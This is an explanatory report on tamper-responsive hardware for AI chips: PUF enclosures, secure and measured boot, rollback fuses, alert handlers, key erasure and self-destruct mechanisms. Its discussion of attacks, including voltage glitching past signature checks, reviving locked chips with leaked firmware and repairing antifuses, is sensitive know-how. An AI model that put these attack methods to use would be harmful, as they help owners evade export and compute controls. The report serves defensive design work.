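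IBM's products illustrate the difference. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues) describes how the 4758 earned the world's first level 4 certificate, under an earlier version of the standard. According to IBM (2000), this happened in November 1998. IBM also sold a version with weaker tamper detection, the Model 13, which reached only level 3.

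Level 4 devices have remained rare. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale, all from IBM or a smaller company called Private Machines. According to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, certificates under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, became historical on 21 September 2026, which rules those products out for new US government purchases. NIST's *Certificate #4558* gives the same expiry date for the IBM 4770's level 4 certificate, issued under FIPS 140-2. The certificate for the earlier IBM 4769, NIST's *Certificate #4079*, had already become historical. sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* lists May 2026 as the expiry date for the certificate of Private Machines' first product. An expired certificate doesn't mean that anyone has broken the device.

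Private Machines' ENFORCER R2 received a new certificate on 9 November 2026, and CybersecTools' *Private Machines Inc* describes the device as engineered to meet level 4 of FIPS 140-3. It is harder to establish how many other level 4 devices are now certified, because NIST's public list, which had 771 active certificates in early December, doesn't show their levels.

The same list includes an AI chip, NVIDIA's H100, which received a certificate in July 2026. The certificate alone doesn't show that the chip responds to tampering, since a product can pass at level 1 or 2 without any intrusion sensors. Even a level 4 certificate shows only that a module passed a laboratory's tests, and a government's best laboratory might break into a module that the testers couldn't.

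### Enclosures that hold the key

A battery-backed module must detect an intrusion and then erase its keys. A device in a physical unclonable function (PUF) enclosure can avoid both steps while it is switched off, because it derives its key from the enclosure each time it starts and has no stored key to steal.

This is possible because manufacturing makes every mesh slightly different. A track may be wider in one place, or two layers closer together, and these differences affect the mesh's electrical properties. At start-up the device measures the mesh at many points, converts the measurements into bits and computes from them the key that decrypts its data. When the power goes off, the key disappears from memory, and no other copy is stored. If someone cuts the casing, the measurements change and the device can no longer compute the right key, so it doesn't need a circuit to detect the damage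 or erase the key.

The measurements also change a little with temperature and age, so the device needs error correction, a mathematical method for recovering the original bits when some of them are wrong. Suppose the mesh gives 1,000 bits and the method can correct up to 50 errors. The key survives a hot day that changes 20 bits, but a drill hole that changes 150 makes it unrecoverable. If the designer sets the limit too low, honest owners will lose their keys in a heatwave, but if it is too high, an attacker may be able to make a small hole without losing the key.

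Because a PUF enclosure needs no battery, it could sit unplugged for years and still produce its key, provided nobody damaged it and the mesh didn't age too much.

The protection is weaker while the device is running, because the key it has computed is present in the processor's wires and registers (the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on). Drilling a hole spoils the next measurement of the casing but does not erase the current key. The device could keep repeating the measurement, but if each one takes seconds, a fast intruder might get the key before the next one finishes. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a PUF may need active sensing alongside it to stop some attacks.

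They also warn that an attacker might read the key while the device is using it, either by placing tiny needles on the wires or by using a laser to detect voltages inside the chip. One response is a "strong" PUF, which has enough random variation to produce many different keys, so the device need not keep reading out the same secret. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because data encrypted with one key needs that same key every time the device decrypts it. The alternative is to arrange the enclosure so that nobody can reach the wires and registers without first destroying the structure that produces the key.

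A device could combine a PUF casing with an active monitor. The casing would protect the key while the device was off, and the monitor would protect it while the device was on, using the ordinary power supply. The device would still need a little stored energy, perhaps in a capacitor, to erase the working copy of the key if someone cut the power.

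## How can a chip detect altered firmware and lock itself?

An owner may be able to escape a chip's rules without drilling into it. Designers usually write such rules in firmware, and a chip has to accept new firmware from time to time, so the owner can try to install a version without the rules. A mesh or temperature sensor would not detect this, so the chip has to check the firmware itself. The best time is at start-up, before the firmware runs.

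### Secure boot and old firmware

Every processor must start by running code that nothing has checked. Manufacturers put this code in read-only memory (ROM), which they fix permanently when they make the chip, so an attacker cannot replace it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how Hopper and Blackwell, two recent generations of NVIDIA data-centre GPU, check their firmware at startup. When the power comes on, a small security processor inside the GPU starts running from ROM, independently of the server's main processor. The server then gives it the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. (A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes it.) The security processor starts that firmware only if the signature is valid. The firmware then authenticates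 and launches the GPU's main control firmware.

The signature covers the hash, so it no longer matches once an owner edits the firmware. The owner could instead sign the edited version with their own private key and supply the matching public key. To prevent this, the chip needs a permanent record of which public key to accept. Samsung stores its public key in its phones' one-time fuses at the factory, according to its *Hardware-Backed Security*.

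Old versions still carry genuine signatures, so if version 5 of the firmware fixes a flaw in version 4, an owner could reinstall version 4 and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in the chip and blocking anything lower. The chip can store this number in fuses, each of which can change only once. If it blows another fuse with each important update, the minimum can rise but never fall. Samsung's phones record the oldest acceptable start-up software this way. However, honest owners can't go back either, even if the new version works badly or contains a rule they never agreed to.

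### A key that depends on the code

Secure boot ends in a single yes-or-no decision, which an attacker can corrupt with a well-timed voltage disturbance. Petrie and Aarne call this the most common physical attack on secure boot.

Measured boot works differently. The chip hashes the code it is about to run and records the result, without necessarily deciding whether the code is acceptable. The DICE standard (Device Identifier Composition Engine) turns this measurement into a key. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), from an industry standards body, gives this as one way to calculate it:

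key = HMAC(device secret, H(firmware))

H is a hash function. HMAC is a standard function that mixes a secret with a message, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from its output to the secret. Each time the chip restarts, the DICE code hashes the firmware and calculates the key from that hash and the device secret. It then blocks access to the device secret until the next restart, wipes any copies from memory, and passes the key to the firmware. Because the firmware can't read the device secret, an altered version can't calculate the key that the original would have received.

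Suppose a chip's firmware stops a training run when the number of operations reaches a cap. The chip has received key K1 and used it to encrypt a half-trained model. The owner changes one byte of the firmware so that it never stops the run, then disturbs the chip's voltage to get the altered firmware past the signature check.

At the next start-up, the firmware has a completely different hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a 64-character code that begins d7a8fbb3. Changing "dog" to "cog" produces a code that begins e4c4d8f3. DICE mixes the new hash with the same device secret and produces K2, which has no usable relation to K1. The altered firmware runs, but it can't decrypt the half-trained model. The chip has not erased anything or raised an alarm. If the owner restores the original byte, the chip calculates K1 again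 and can decrypt the model.

This locks the old data, but the chip can still compute. K2 works for new data, so the owner could train another model from scratch.

A legitimate update also changes the hash, so an owner who installed one would lose access to everything encrypted under the old key. *Open Profile for DICE*, from Google's embedded software project Pigweed, avoids this by deriving two keys. The attestation key depends on the code and changes with every update. The sealing key, which protects stored data, depends on whose signatures the chip accepts, whether the chip is in normal or debugging mode, and some optional hidden values. It survives updates because it doesn't depend on the hash of the code.

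In the example above, the altered firmware would receive the same sealing key as the original and could open the model, because the owner had changed only the code. Pigweed therefore warns that sealing works well only alongside a check on what the chip boots. The attestation key would still change, so the owner could not pass the altered firmware off as the approved version. Pigweed also describes an optional hardware feature that ties sealing keys to version numbers, so that firmware can open data encrypted by older versions but not by newer ones. An owner who reinstalled version 4 would then be unable to read anything sealed under version 5.

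DICE also requires considerable trust in the manufacturer. The standard allows a manufacturer to update the DICE code, and these updates should not normally change the key, so a customer can't detect them from the key. According to the standard, the manufacturer or the owner may also know the device secret, depending on how it got into the chip. Anyone who knows the secret can calculate K1 on a laptop, so if the purpose is to restrict the owner, the owner must never learn it. One of Pigweed's methods derives the secret partly from randomness generated on the chip, so that no outside party ever handles all of it.

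### Refuse, repair, withhold or lock

A designer can choose among four responses to altered firmware:

| Response | Effect of the altered firmware | How the chip recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | The firmware never runs | The owner installs a signed version |
| Restore a good copy | The chip replaces the firmware | Automatically, or with a technician's help |
| Withhold keys | The firmware runs but can't open old data | The owner restores the original code |
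| Lock permanently | The chip blows a fuse | It never fully recovers |

Security engineers mostly favour the second. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft that NIST finalised in May 2018, is based on three principles: protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and restore the firmware to a sound state. The guidelines cover graphics processors as well as ordinary start-up software. Regenscheid was worried about attacks that leave a computer inoperable, perhaps permanently, whereas someone designing a self-disabling chip may want permanent failure.

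Restoring a good copy of the firmware can also enforce rules. If an owner removes a cap on training and the chip reinstalls the version with the cap, the owner gains nothing. An honest owner whose firmware becomes corrupted gets a working chip back.

The best reason for a permanent lock is that it limits how many times an attacker can try on each chip. Suppose a voltage disturbance fools the signature check once in 1,000 tries. If the chip merely refuses to start, the attacker can reset it and try again. At ten seconds a try, success takes about three hours on average, though the attacker has to repeat the attack at every restart. If one failure locks the chip for good, the attacker will ruin about 1,000 chips for each success. A designer could compromise by allowing 20 failures and counting them in fuses, which a reset can't clear. The attacker would then have about a 2% chance with each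 chip and would need about 50 chips for each success, while one bad update wouldn't lock an owner's chip.

But a permanent lock also gives outsiders a way to destroy the chip. Firmware often arrives over a network, so if a chip locks itself whenever it finds bad firmware, anyone who can get a corrupted file into its storage can disable it remotely, without a signing key. The chip would then have an unintended remote command channel. Checking the signature before storing new firmware, as well as at start-up, would prevent many of these attacks, but it would not help if an intruder could write to the storage directly.

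### OpenTitan's alert system

The public documentation for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, shows how a chip can combine several of these responses. The *Alert Handler Technical Specification* defines alerts as events that should never happen and might indicate an attack, such as corrupted data, a forbidden operation on the encryption circuits, or a sensor reading of abnormal voltage. A dedicated circuit, the alert handler, collects alerts from around the chip and first signals the processor to handle them. If the processor doesn't respond, perhaps because an attacker controls it, the alert handler can act on its own.

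OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Shutdown Module* sets out four steps for the first version of the chip:

1. The alert handler sends the processor an interrupt that it can't ignore.
2. The chip wipes its secrets.
3. The chip enters "virtual scrap", a state meant to stop it running code or using its encryption circuits.
4. The chip resets.

Under the suggested settings, a single fatal alert starts this sequence. The interrupt step takes one clock cycle and the next two steps take ten cycles each. The reset therefore begins about 21 cycles after the sequence starts, or about a fifth of a microsecond at 100 million cycles a second.

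The alert handler can also wait for more alerts before starting the sequence. In an example from OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the chip tolerates 15 alerts and starts the sequence on the 16th. Alternatively, a timer can start it if the processor leaves a single alert unanswered for too long. Once the sequence starts, software can still stop it by clearing a counter, unless the designer has locked that option.

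An attacker might try to cut the wires that carry the alerts, so the alert handler tests them at random intervals, typically every few microseconds, and treats a missing reply as an alert. Each signal also travels on a pair of wires that should always carry opposite values, so forcing one to a fixed value is likely to be detected. The circuits that carry out the four steps also monitor the alert handler. If its test signals stop for too long, they act without a command. A chip with an expiring licence also responds to a missing signal, but here both the sender and the receiver are inside the chip.

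Invalid firmware leads to the same shutdown. OpenTitan can store two copies of its firmware, and if the first is invalid, the start-up code can try the second when its policy allows. If it finds no usable copy, it raises an alert, disables the encryption circuits and all memory except the ROM, and enters a loop hardened against voltage disturbances. This state, called "virtual scrap", lasts until the chip is reset, when the start-up code checks the firmware again.

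OpenTitan's suggested settings would need changing before the chip could enforce rules against its owner. They sort alerts into four classes, and only the two most serious cause a shutdown. Alerts from the physical sensors fall into a class for malfunctions, which triggers no response, presumably because voltage and temperature often vary for harmless reasons. The start-up code locks the settings only for fatal alerts, so software that runs later, including the owner's, can change how the chip responds to the rest. A chip returned for fault analysis should have all alerts switched off, so a designer would also have to control who could put a chip into that state.

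### A phone that blows a fuse

Millions of Samsung phones contain a one-time fuse, called the Knox Warranty Bit, that permanently records unauthorised firmware. The phone blows the fuse when it detects that it has loaded an unsigned kernel (the core of its operating system) or that someone has disabled a critical security feature. Reinstalling the official software doesn't restore the fuse.

The phone uses the fuse's value when it decrypts keys tied to the device. Once the fuse blows, those keys and the data they protect become inaccessible. This resembles DICE, except that restoring the original code doesn't bring the old key back. The owner may still be able to use the phone after a factory reset, but not for Samsung Pay or a work profile, which keeps an employer's data separate.

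So a manufacturer can sell ordinary customers a product with a permanent, locally triggered lock. But Samsung had an easier task than the designer of a self-disabling AI chip. It only wanted to protect data and certain services, so it could accept a locked phone that still made calls. A locked AI chip that could still train models might not be acceptable.

Owners also need to know what will trigger such a lock, and Samsung's support pages are inconsistent on this. *My Knox cloud services solutions don’t start* lists an older Android version as one cause, but according to *Why do I see ‘Your device is not authorized to enter Knox mode’*, going back to a previous version does not blow the fuse. A phone owner might lose their photographs through a mistake, while a data-centre operator would want a clear answer before installing anything on 10,000 chips.

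### What NVIDIA's chips already have

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already have many of these mechanisms, including secure boot. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that once the firmware has loaded, hardware prevents anyone from modifying it until the next reset. NVIDIA's *Security*, a guide to its DGX B200 server, says that a feature called Secure Flash stops anyone from installing unsigned firmware.

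There is less evidence on rollback. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that, for customers using its secure AI features, going back from version 1.8.0 or later of one firmware package to version 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". This could mean that the chip refuses the older version or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong. NVIDIA's *Bootloader Ratcheting* is clearer about an older product line for cars. It says that a failed version check sends the system into recovery mode or makes it try another copy of its start-up software.

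A 2026 firmware package that NVIDIA lists for its GB200 systems includes a signed recovery version for repairs, along with separate firmware for the GPUs and several supporting chips. Regenscheid notes that a computer may contain tens or hundreds of small controllers, each with its own firmware. Secure boot on the GPU protects a rule only if the rule runs on the GPU. If a network controller enforces the rule, that controller needs its own firmware check.

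NVIDIA's chips can also support withholding keys through attestation. In NVIDIA's confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the data centre's operator, a verification service checks a Blackwell GPU's attestation before the workload receives any secrets. Altered firmware should fail the check. The GPU doesn't lock itself in this case, because the decision to withhold the secrets is made outside the chip.

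NVIDIA could therefore build the milder responses largely from existing parts. A permanent lock would need more, such as the function-destroying fuses that Ansari rated as still needing research.

### What the check misses

A valid signature shows who signed the firmware but not whether the firmware is harmless. If NVIDIA signed a version with a serious bug, every GPU that accepts NVIDIA's signature would run it. Those GPUs would also run harmful firmware signed with a stolen key, or firmware that a government forced the company to sign. An attacker may also be able to exploit a bug in signed firmware while it runs, without altering the firmware, so the hash at the next start-up would be normal.

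If a rule depends on a chip's settings, an owner might be able to turn it off without changing the firmware's hash. The Linux documentation describes a way to change some of a Hopper or Blackwell GPU's settings without updating its firmware, including those for its confidential computing mode and the links that join it to other GPUs. The DICE standard lets manufacturers include configuration data in the measurement, but doesn't require it.

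The check can also fail when nobody has tampered with the chip. A power cut during an update may leave a mix of old and new firmware, and worn memory can change a single bit. Both produce a wrong hash, so the chip can't distinguish these faults from an attack. Petrie and Aarne therefore include keeping false alarms rare among their design goals. If one chip in 10,000 had such a fault each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about ten cases a year. With a stored recovery copy, most of those chips would soon be running again, but if a single failed check triggered a permanent lock, the operator would have to replace all ten.

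## Does erasing keys make an AI chip unusable?

A hardware security module is built to guard keys, so a thief who makes it erase them is left with nothing of value. People buy AI chips for arithmetic. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, by the figure Petrie and Aarne use, and none of those operations requires a secret. A chip that has lost its keys will therefore keep calculating unless its designers have made the calculations depend on something the tamper response destroys.

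Whether erasure is enough depends on who opened the chip. Someone trying to steal a company's AI model gains little from a working chip with an empty memory. For this case, Petrie and Aarne recommend erasing all data and keys and making sure people learn of the intrusion, so that nobody trusts the same chip with new secrets. Each chip could frequently send an "all OK" message, and staff would investigate any chip that stopped sending it. Erasure does less to stop an owner who opens a chip to escape a limit on training, because that owner wants the chip's computing power and has probably copied everything else beforehand.

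### What the holder keeps

A tamper response can take progressively more away from whoever holds the chip:

| The chip loses | The holder keeps |
|---|---|
| Its attestation key | All the computing power, but no way to prove what the chip is or what it has run |
| The keys to its stored models | All the computing power, and any models saved elsewhere |
| The key to its firmware or calibration data | Intact circuits that can't start until the holder replaces the missing data |
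| Essential circuits | Scrap |

Losing the attestation key hurts an owner who rents out computing power, because customers who check attestations would refuse to send their data to the chip. It can also prevent the chip from joining a cluster of intact chips. The largest AI models are trained on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and FlexHEG would encrypt those exchanges. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, each guarantee processor generates a random session key and encrypts it with the public keys of the chips allowed to receive its data. A chip that has lost its private key can't recover the session key, so it can't decrypt the data.

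However, an owner with 10,000 chips could open all of them, bypass the guarantee processors and connect the chips to each other without encryption. If the tamper response had erased only keys, this cluster could train a model about as well as before. The owner couldn't prove anything about the training to outsiders, but an owner who is openly breaking the rules may not care.

If a chip erases the keys to stored models, its owner loses any models they haven't backed up. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues describe a FlexHEG rule that could make backups harder. A model trained with more than a set amount of computation could leave the chip only in encrypted form, and only other FlexHEG chips could decrypt it. An opened chip couldn't run such a model. If the best models were available only in this form, an intact chip would be worth much more than an opened one, which might deter many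 owners from opening theirs. It wouldn't deter a government that could train a good enough model from scratch.

### One leaked copy

A GPU can't do useful work until its control processors have firmware. (NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 of these small processors each.) A designer could therefore encrypt the stored firmware and have the tamper response destroy the key. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing the same with the chip's "tuned coefficients", the settings a manufacturer adjusts to make a chip run properly. These might include the exact timing of signals between the processor and its memory.

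Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker. Chips of the same model usually run the same firmware, so an owner with 10,000 locked chips needs only one readable copy to revive them all. One employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Secure boot wouldn't necessarily help, because the leaked copy still has a valid signature. The chip could refuse any firmware that had not come through its own decryption circuit. But by then the attacker has already opened the enclosure, and might get past that check with a voltage disturbance or by writing the firmware directly into the chip's memory.

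Giving each chip a different key doesn't solve the problem if all the keys decrypt to the same firmware. The missing data itself has to differ from chip to chip.

Erasing a chip's calibration settings may make it unusable, because manufacturing makes every chip slightly different. But the manufacturer found those settings by testing the chip, and an attacker who obtained the test procedure could repeat it. If retuning a chip took an hour, ten test machines could retune 10,000 chips in about six weeks, which would delay a government but not stop it. The attacker might also be able to use cautious settings that work on every chip but run it somewhat slower.

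A random number would be harder to recover, because no performance test would reveal it. The factory could burn a different random number into each chip's fuses and design the multiplication circuits to work only while the tamper circuit supplied the same number. After an intrusion, the tamper circuit would erase its copy. The attacker would have to read the fuses in every chip with laboratory equipment or bypass the comparison between the two numbers. If a single circuit made the comparison, the attacker could force its output to "match", so the designer would need thousands of separate checks, similar to the security blocks in Petrie's licensing design.

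Unique data of this kind forces an attacker to work on every chip, whereas shared firmware only has to leak once. But the manufacturer would also have to destroy its own record of the numbers, because an employee could leak any copy kept for repairing chips after false alarms. Without the record, nobody could easily revive a chip after a false alarm. The owner would then be about as badly off as if the tamper response had wrecked the circuits, which has the advantage of not requiring anyone to keep a secret.

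### Wrecking the circuits

Petrie and Aarne give three options for permanently damaging an AI chip. They differ mainly in how early the manufacturer has to plan for them.

Antifuses have to be part of the chip's design from the start. An antifuse is the reverse of an ordinary fuse: it starts disconnected, and a high voltage permanently closes it. Petrie and colleagues would scatter thousands or millions of them through a GPU and alter components such as the multipliers so that they stop working when a nearby antifuse closes. Small capacitors beside the antifuses would store the energy to close them, so they could close without the main power supply.

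They favour antifuses partly because an attacker can't reset them by depositing electrons, which could work on memory that stores bits as trapped charge. Burying the antifuses far from the chip's surface would protect them further. But the 2024 report leaves open whether an automated focused ion beam could repair them quickly, and the method depends on the answer. If a chip has a million closed antifuses and each repair takes a minute, one machine needs nearly two years per chip, and the attacker would do better to buy new chips. At 100 repairs a second, the machine needs less than three hours per chip.

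The attacker may not need to repair all the antifuses. Manufacturers already sell GPUs with some faulty sections switched off, so a partly working chip can still be useful. If each antifuse disabled one multiplier, repairing a tenth of them would restore roughly a tenth of the chip's arithmetic. About a tenth would also remain if the capacitors ran out of energy after closing 90% of the antifuses. The designer could instead put antifuses on shared circuits, such as those that distribute data to many multipliers, so that a few surviving multipliers would be useless. However, a chip has fewer shared circuits than multipliers, so the attacker would have fewer places to repair. Doing both would probably be best.

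Larger capacitors placed near the chip could damage it when the sensors detect tampering. They would charge during normal operation, then discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage far above what its transistors can withstand. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting because it needs only fairly simple additional circuits and no changes to the main piece of silicon.

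The designer would have to show that the surge damaged the multipliers, because it might instead burn out a power component on the circuit board, which a technician could replace. An attacker who got past the sensors could also disconnect the capacitors, which are separate from the silicon, but would have to work inside the chip to disable millions of antifuses.

The most experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive material that releases intense heat very quickly. A manufacturer would put it on the chip's surface, and a small electrical pulse would ignite it. Petrie and colleagues say it could be added during packaging, when the manufacturer mounts the finished silicon in its protective housing. The silicon's design therefore wouldn't have to change, but adding nanothermite to a chip already in a data centre would be much harder.

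Burning the chip with nanothermite would certainly make it unusable and could also stop a rival from studying the design. But Petrie and colleagues warn that nanothermite could complicate manufacturing and be unsafe if badly designed. Petrie and Aarne note that an NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The nanothermite would have to sit next to such a chip for years without igniting, but still ignite reliably when needed.

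With any of these methods, an attacker might try to cut the connection between the sensors and the mechanism that damages the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently. A designer could pair each group of antifuses with its own sensor and capacitor, so that cutting one connection would save only one part of the chip.

The choice also affects how soon the protection could matter. Petrie and Aarne estimate it would take one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading AI chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become too weak for the most advanced AI development. With a December 2026 start, chips with built-in antifuses would displace the rest between 2030 and 2034. Slower growth in chip production would delay this, since older chips would remain a larger share of the total. Petrie and Aarne think a separate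 team could finish retrofitted FlexHEG hardware in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate, and capacitors would suit that schedule better than antifuses.

### The Vermont and Marvell circuits

Engineers have built a circuit that deliberately destroys part of itself, though on a much smaller scale than an AI chip. Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues (2024), from the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell, presented it at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) in *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction and 3.48×10⁻⁵ Bit Error Rate*. Harper, in *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'*, reports that they demonstrated it on a 3-nanometre test chip. This manufacturing process is more advanced than the one used for the H100.

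The circuit is a PUF that derives its key from variations in the chip's transistors instead of from an enclosure. A device can wipe the working copy of the key from memory, but the transistors will produce the same key at the next start-up. Cutting open the casing doesn't change the transistors, so it doesn't change the key either. To erase the key permanently, the device has to damage the transistors or their wiring.

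Hunt-Schroeder told IEEE Spectrum that he was motivated by reports of researchers cloning another type of PUF with a scanning electron microscope (Moore, 2024, *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes*). His team's circuit applies 2.5 volts to the lines that lead to the key-generating transistors, which are built for less than 1 volt. This causes two kinds of damage. The higher current knocks metal atoms out of place in the narrowest wires until gaps open up, an effect called electromigration. The voltage also breaks down the thin layer of insulation inside each transistor, which causes a short circuit.

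The error rate in the paper's title, 3.48×10⁻⁵, measures how reliably the PUF produces its key before anyone destroys it. That is about 35 wrong bits per million. Without error correction, roughly one in 110 readings of a 256-bit key would contain a mistake, so modest error correction should be enough to avoid locking out honest owners. The rate doesn't measure how completely or quickly the high voltage destroys the key. If the destruction took several seconds, a fast intruder might stop it halfway.

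For an AI chip with this PUF, the main limitation is that the circuit would destroy the key but leave the chip's multipliers intact, and a leaked copy of the firmware might make them usable again. Marvell describes the technology as self-destructing encryption keys. Hunt-Schroeder made a stronger claim to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days, saying that the damage leaves devices within the chip inoperable. Both descriptions can be true, since a chip that needs the key to start would stop working without it.

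The experiment is more encouraging for antifuses, many of which work by the same breakdown of insulation. The Vermont team showed that a circuit can deliberately cause this breakdown in very small, modern transistors. An AI chip designer would still have to deliver the damaging voltage to places scattered among tens of billions of transistors, and keep it away from them the rest of the time.

Hunt-Schroeder and Tian Xia, the professor who led the research, told Seven Days that tampering with a device's metal case could trigger the destruction, but so could an owner typing in a code before recycling a laptop. If a chip accepted such a code over a network, it could be destroyed by remote command, even if its manufacturer had added the circuit to guard against tampering. Xia also mentioned military equipment whose data should not outlast a mission. By October 2024, Xia and Hunt-Schroeder had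 applied for a patent but didn't know how or when they would bring the technology to market.

### Locks that somebody can open

Marvell also showed a way to replace a compromised key without replacing the chip. Its reconfigurable PUF, which Hunt-Schroeder presented at a conference on electronics for the US government soon after ISSCC, can regroup its transistors to produce a new key and invalidate the old one. The owner avoids the long process of getting a new chip approved and bought. This would help an air force that suspected someone had copied a key, but it would not stop an owner who had opened a chip to use it without restrictions.

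A reversible lock would have to stop an AI chip from doing arithmetic. In FlexHEG, the guarantee processor could block the chip's data or restrict its power. A less severe lock could limit the chip to a small cluster, with slow connections to everything outside it. The owner could then keep running small jobs while someone investigated.

These locks work well as long as the enclosure is intact. Once an attacker gets inside, a reversible lock leaves them much more to work with than permanent damage would, because the AI chip is still complete and they have as much time as they want to find a way around the lock. They might rewire the power supply or replace the guarantee processor. They can also ruin a hundred chips while learning how to unlock the next 10,000.

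Somebody must also be able to open a reversible lock. If the owner can, the lock can't enforce rules against them. If the manufacturer can, repairs are simple, but anyone who steals or buys the manufacturer's unlocking key can unlock every chip. The manufacturer's government might also order it to unlock an ally's chips or leave a rival's locked. An owner whose chips had locked after a false alarm would then depend on that government's decision.

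Several parties could share the power to unlock chips, but a few of them might then be able to block an unlock, as with shared licensing. The parties might also change. Petrie and colleagues would let each firmware update change who can approve the next update and how many votes it needs. If unlocking followed the same rules, a buyer who trusted the original group could find a different group in charge a few years later. Fixing the group permanently in hardware would prevent this, but then nobody could replace a member that lost its key or ceased to exist.

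Whoever had the power to unlock chips would need a way to decide which ones to unlock. If a chip locked because a cooling system failed, an inspector can confirm that the enclosure is undamaged and approve it. It is much harder to tell whether an opened chip has hidden changes, as IBM's engineers found with their security modules. A careful authority would probably refuse to unlock any chip with a broken enclosure, so the owner of such a chip would gain little from a reversible lock.

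This favours two levels of response, as in IBM's 4770. A temporary lock is enough for invalid firmware, a missing licence or a moderately low temperature. A broken mesh is much stronger evidence of an attack, and a temporary lock is no longer reliable once the mesh is broken. Permanently damaging the chip makes more sense in that case, provided false alarms from the mesh are rare enough.

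## Can a tamper-responsive enclosure be fitted to data-centre AI chips?

IBM could bury the 4758's electronics in solid resin because they gave off little heat and a customer could replace the whole card if it failed. An AI chip runs much hotter, exchanges far more data with other chips and sits in a system that technicians regularly have to repair. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reconciling tamper protection with these practical needs as an unsolved research problem. None of them looks impossible to meet, but no developer has publicly shown a tamper-responsive enclosure around a working data-centre GPU.

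### Getting the heat out

An enclosure around a B200 would have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat, whereas a standard expansion slot supplies a plug-in card with at most 75 watts. Most existing data centres cool their chips with fans, but NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 closely linked GPUs, pipes liquid to a cooling plate on each chip. Liquid-cooled trays are shorter than air-cooled ones, so the chips can be packed more tightly and linked by shorter cables, which reduce cost and delay. An enclosure that pushed the chips apart could therefore slow the whole system even if it kept them cool.

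Petrie and Aarne consider two places for the barrier. It can run between the chip and its cooling plate, in which case all the heat has to pass through the barrier itself. The temperature difference across a flat layer is:

ΔT = P × d / (k × A)

The temperature difference across a layer of the enclosure is Pd/(kA), where P is the heat in watts, d is the layer's thickness, k is how well the material conducts heat and A is the area. For a chip producing 1,200 watts from 16 square centimetres of silicon, roughly the size of a B200, a millimetre of ordinary epoxy resin (k of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree) would need a difference of 3,750 °C. The chip would fail long before it got that hot. A layer a tenth as thick, in a material that conducts 25 times better, would add only 15 °C, or 25 °C for a 2,000-watt chip of the same size. Those figures might be tolerable, but the designer would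 have to fit a mesh that is hard to bridge within a layer a tenth of a millimetre thick.

The barrier can instead surround both the chip and its cooling plate, so that moving air or liquid carries the heat out. Air cooling needs big openings, because removing 1,200 watts takes about 66 litres of air a second if the air warms by 15 °C. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the vents with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe. Radio sensors would measure the foam's particular shape, so drilling through it would change the reading. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) explored radio sensing for a whole server, though foam vents on a hot GPU would be a harder test.

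Liquid cooling is easier to enclose. Water that warms by 10 °C can remove the same heat through a narrow pipe at 1.7 litres a minute. The pipe could cross the barrier behind a porous protective layer. Alternatively, a heat exchanger at the barrier could pass heat from a closed loop of liquid inside to a separate loop outside. The outside liquid would then never enter the enclosure, so there would be no pipe through which to insert a probe. However, any pump inside must last as long as the chips, because nobody can open the enclosure to replace it.

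### Power and data through the barrier

Power also has to pass through the enclosure. A GPU's circuits run at about 1 volt, so a 1,200-watt chip needs over 1,000 amps. Supplying the same power at 50 volts takes only 24 amps. A barrier around the whole circuit board can keep the voltage converters inside and let in only a modest cable, while a barrier around the bare chip has to let in enough metal to carry the full current.

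Securing the data links is demanding too. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with other GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connections and 128 over the slower links to the rest of the data centre. Any data that crosses the enclosure needs encryption, since an attacker can tap a cable without touching the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne assume that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 operations. NVLink traffic would then take 900 billion × 75, or about 68 trillion operations a second, 3% of an H100's capacity. Memory traffic would take 11%, so it makes sense to put the memory inside the enclosure, as FlexHEG does.

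The encryption problem has become easier since that estimate. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. A designer who enclosed each of those GPUs separately might not need new encryption circuits, but would have to make sure the tamper response could erase the existing circuits' keys.

### One chip, one board, one tray or one rack

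A barrier could go around anything from a single chip to a full rack. The surface areas below are rough estimates, and the chip counts assume four GPUs in a tray and 72 in a rack.

| Barrier around | Outer surface | Chips lost per trigger | Repair | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 0.01 m² | 1 | Replace the chip or its board | Longest, because the manufacturer has to design it in |
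| One board | 0.05 m² | 1 | Replace the board | Long, since each type of board needs its own enclosure |
| One tray | 0.8 m² | 4 | Replace the tray | Shorter, if it fits a standard tray |
| One rack | 9 m² | 72 | Rely on spares inside, or replace the rack | Probably the shortest of the four |

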